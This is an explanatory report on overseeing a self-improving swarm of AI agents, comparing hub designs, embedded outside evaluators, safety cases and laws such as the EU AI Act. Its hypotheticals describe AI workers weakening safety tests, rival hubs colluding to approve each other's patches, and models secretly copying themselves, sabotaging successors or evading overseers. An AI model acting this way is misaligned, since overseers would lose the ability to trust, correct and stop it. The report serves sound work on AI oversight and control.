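Nobody is known to have run a large self-improving swarm under any of these designs, but developers and researchers have tried something similar to parts of each.

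| Proposal | Nearest thing in use or tested | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded services | Single-purpose AI tools, such as translation software | Whether services could run a whole laboratory without turning into an agent |
| Separate jobs | Alignment research by AI agents, with tests chosen by people and a separate scoring program | Whether the separation lasts when workers can improve nearly everything |
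| Several hubs | Panels of AI judges, which corrected more mistakes when the judges ran on different models | Rival hubs that each direct workers |
| Guardrail without goals | Anthropic's automated monitor, which checks agents' actions before they take effect | A purely predictive system judging a more capable agent |
| Four layers | Trading halts on stock exchanges and logs that reveal tampering | All four layers working together on AI agents |

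The comparisons are loose. Trading halts, for example, were designed for traders who cannot rewrite the exchange. Tomašev and colleagues say that many of their measures still need to be developed in practice.

### The laboratory with one hub and with several

Suppose a worker writes a patch that keeps every safety test but shortens each one, so the suite runs in half the time. With a single hub, the patch might be in use everywhere within hours. If an audit found the problem, the overseers could trace it to one approval, inspect one set of plans and order one rollback. A central hub can also detect the same mistake in many workers' results and contain it, as centralised teams did to some extent in Kim and colleagues' experiments. But if the hub accepts the shorter tests, no other system has the authority to overrule it.

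With divided authority, a second hub could plant faults in a small model, find that the shortened tests miss some of them, and veto the patch. This is the best case for dividing authority, because one system that thinks differently is enough to protect the tests.

The same design can also fail without anyone breaking a rule. The planning system sets a time limit and leaves the tests' quality to the approval system. The approval system confirms that every test is still there and leaves their quality to the auditors. The auditors confirm that the patch went through every required step. Each has done its job, but the tests no longer work. Tomašev and colleagues call the difficulty of assigning responsibility in such cases the "problem of many hands". The laboratory could reduce it by making one named person responsible for each condition in the original instruction.

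Rival hubs might also compete for computers, or learn to be lenient with one another. Tomašev and colleagues cite research showing that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high by observing the market, without communicating. Similarly, a hub might learn that when it approves another hub's patches, its own get approved more often. Blocking messages between the hubs would not prevent this. The laboratory could remove part of the incentive by having each hub review patches without knowing which hub proposed them.

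A single hub can stop a fast-spreading mistake sooner than several hubs can, provided it notices the mistake. If the number of misled workers doubles with each round of messages and several hubs need three extra rounds to agree on a halt, eight times as many workers will be misled. The overseers could avoid this delay by letting any one hub halt the swarm. But if five hubs each raised a false alarm on 1% of days, the swarm would stop needlessly on about 18 days a year, compared with about 4 for one hub.

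For this laboratory, the most sensible compromise seems to be to use one hub for planning and keep approval, audit and the power to stop work outside it. The overseers could still inspect the plans in one place, and a misguided plan would need approval from a system the hub does not control. Approvals would be slower, however, so the laboratory would be tempted to merge the systems again whenever it fell behind a competitor.

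### Evaluators inside the laboratory

The company that divides the hub's powers can also reunite them, which is one reason to involve outsiders. Until recently, outside testers often saw a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally. For example, a misaligned model might secretly run copies of itself or sabotage its successor. If the company never releases its hub, outsiders who test models only before release would not test it at all.

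*Embedded evaluators* are outside experts who work within a company and examine its systems during development. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also works with Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already runs a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation, while a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

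In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire analyses models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, while METR examines alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

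Apollo's assignment comes closest to what a laboratory with a hub would need. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six people will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. They will look at training, testing and internal use, and examine whether a model's reasoning would reveal such an attempt. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the limits on its work.

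Those limits have drawn criticism. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised employee-like access in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

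Embedded evaluators can therefore get access to a hub used only inside a laboratory, if the laboratory lets them, but they could not read most of its work. At the overseers' pace of eight patches a person each day, six evaluators would examine about 4,100 patches in four months, which is roughly what the workers produce in one day. They would do better to test the controls, for instance by planting a weakened safety test and seeing who reports it. They should also be able to speak privately to any of the five overseers, since a tired overseer may know which checks people have stopped doing.

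### Safety cases for a system that keeps changing

Evaluators have more to examine if the laboratory first writes a *safety case* explaining why it thinks the hub is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and notes that safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that safety cases can also inform decisions about internal use, so they can cover a hub that never leaves the laboratory.

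The laboratory's main claim might be that no worker can weaken the safety tests without a person finding out within a day. To support this, it would have to show that every change to the tests passes through one gate, that the gate detects weakened tests, and that its alerts reach the overseers even if the hub tries to block them. Each of these claims needs evidence, such as access records or results from planted faults. If any of them fails, the main claim is no longer supported, and everyone can see which one failed.

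A self-improving hub can make such an argument out of date before anyone finishes it. If the case takes two weeks to write and workers revise the hub daily, the finished case describes a version fourteen revisions old. The laboratory could base the case mainly on parts the workers cannot change, such as the gate and the stop controls, and list the events that would make it invalid, including a new orchestrator.

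OpenAI published a proposal on safety cases in September 2026 and, according to Mowshowitz, presents its embedded assessments as a complement to its own safety cases. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests combining the two by having the developer state its safety claims and the evaluators try to confirm or disprove them and publish the results. The company would then not be judging its own claims, but it would still choose which ones to make. Evaluators would provide a stronger check if they could add claims of their own, such as "the overseers have stopped the swarm successfully this month".

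### Voluntary promises and binding law

A company could abandon any of these checks. The Associated Press reported that six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump in September 2026, and that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the company's board. OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord. An auditor of internal controls could examine a hub that is never released. But the accord is voluntary and does not apply to laboratories that have not signed it. Tom's Guide also notes that companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see and investigate.

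Laws can require what the accord only encourages. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists SB 315 in Illinois, which provides for audits, among the transparency bills that Anthropic has backed. These audits would cover the hub only if they applied to systems a developer uses internally as well as those it offers to customers. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now considers transparency laws insufficient. He wants qualified third parties to test models for dangers including loss of control and automated AI research, and a government agency to have the power to block unsafe models. He compares this to inspecting aircraft before they enter service. A developer might never release a hub to customers, so the law would need to require testing before staff start using it.

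Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act already requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions, override its output and bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or a similar procedure. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Act does not clearly require the organisation using the system to put the provider's oversight measures into practice. They also doubt that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time, or that stopping and reversing its actions will always be feasible.

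Article 14 would probably not apply to the laboratory's hub. A system counts as high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products or if its intended use falls within one of eight areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Coordinating AI research is not one of those areas, and the Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research and development. The hub might become high-risk if the laboratory also used it to evaluate its human staff, because managing employees is a listed use. Even then, the duty would not apply until 2 December 2027. The EU has postponed it to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

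The Act has separate rules for the general-purpose models on which agents run. Under the code of practice that explains these rules, providers of the most advanced models must address the risk of loss of control, but Gardhouse and colleagues find little in the code about emergency stops or other ways to control agents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses both the European rules and California's law on frontier AI. It applies the company's risk process to released models and "in some cases" to internal ones that might circumvent oversight. A hub that could evade its overseers seems to be such a case, but the framework does not specify which internal models qualify.

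Courts can also examine internal systems, usually after something has gone wrong. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and according to ITPro, the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI can contest these allegations. The attack began in an internal test, so a company can face legal action over AI agents it never released.
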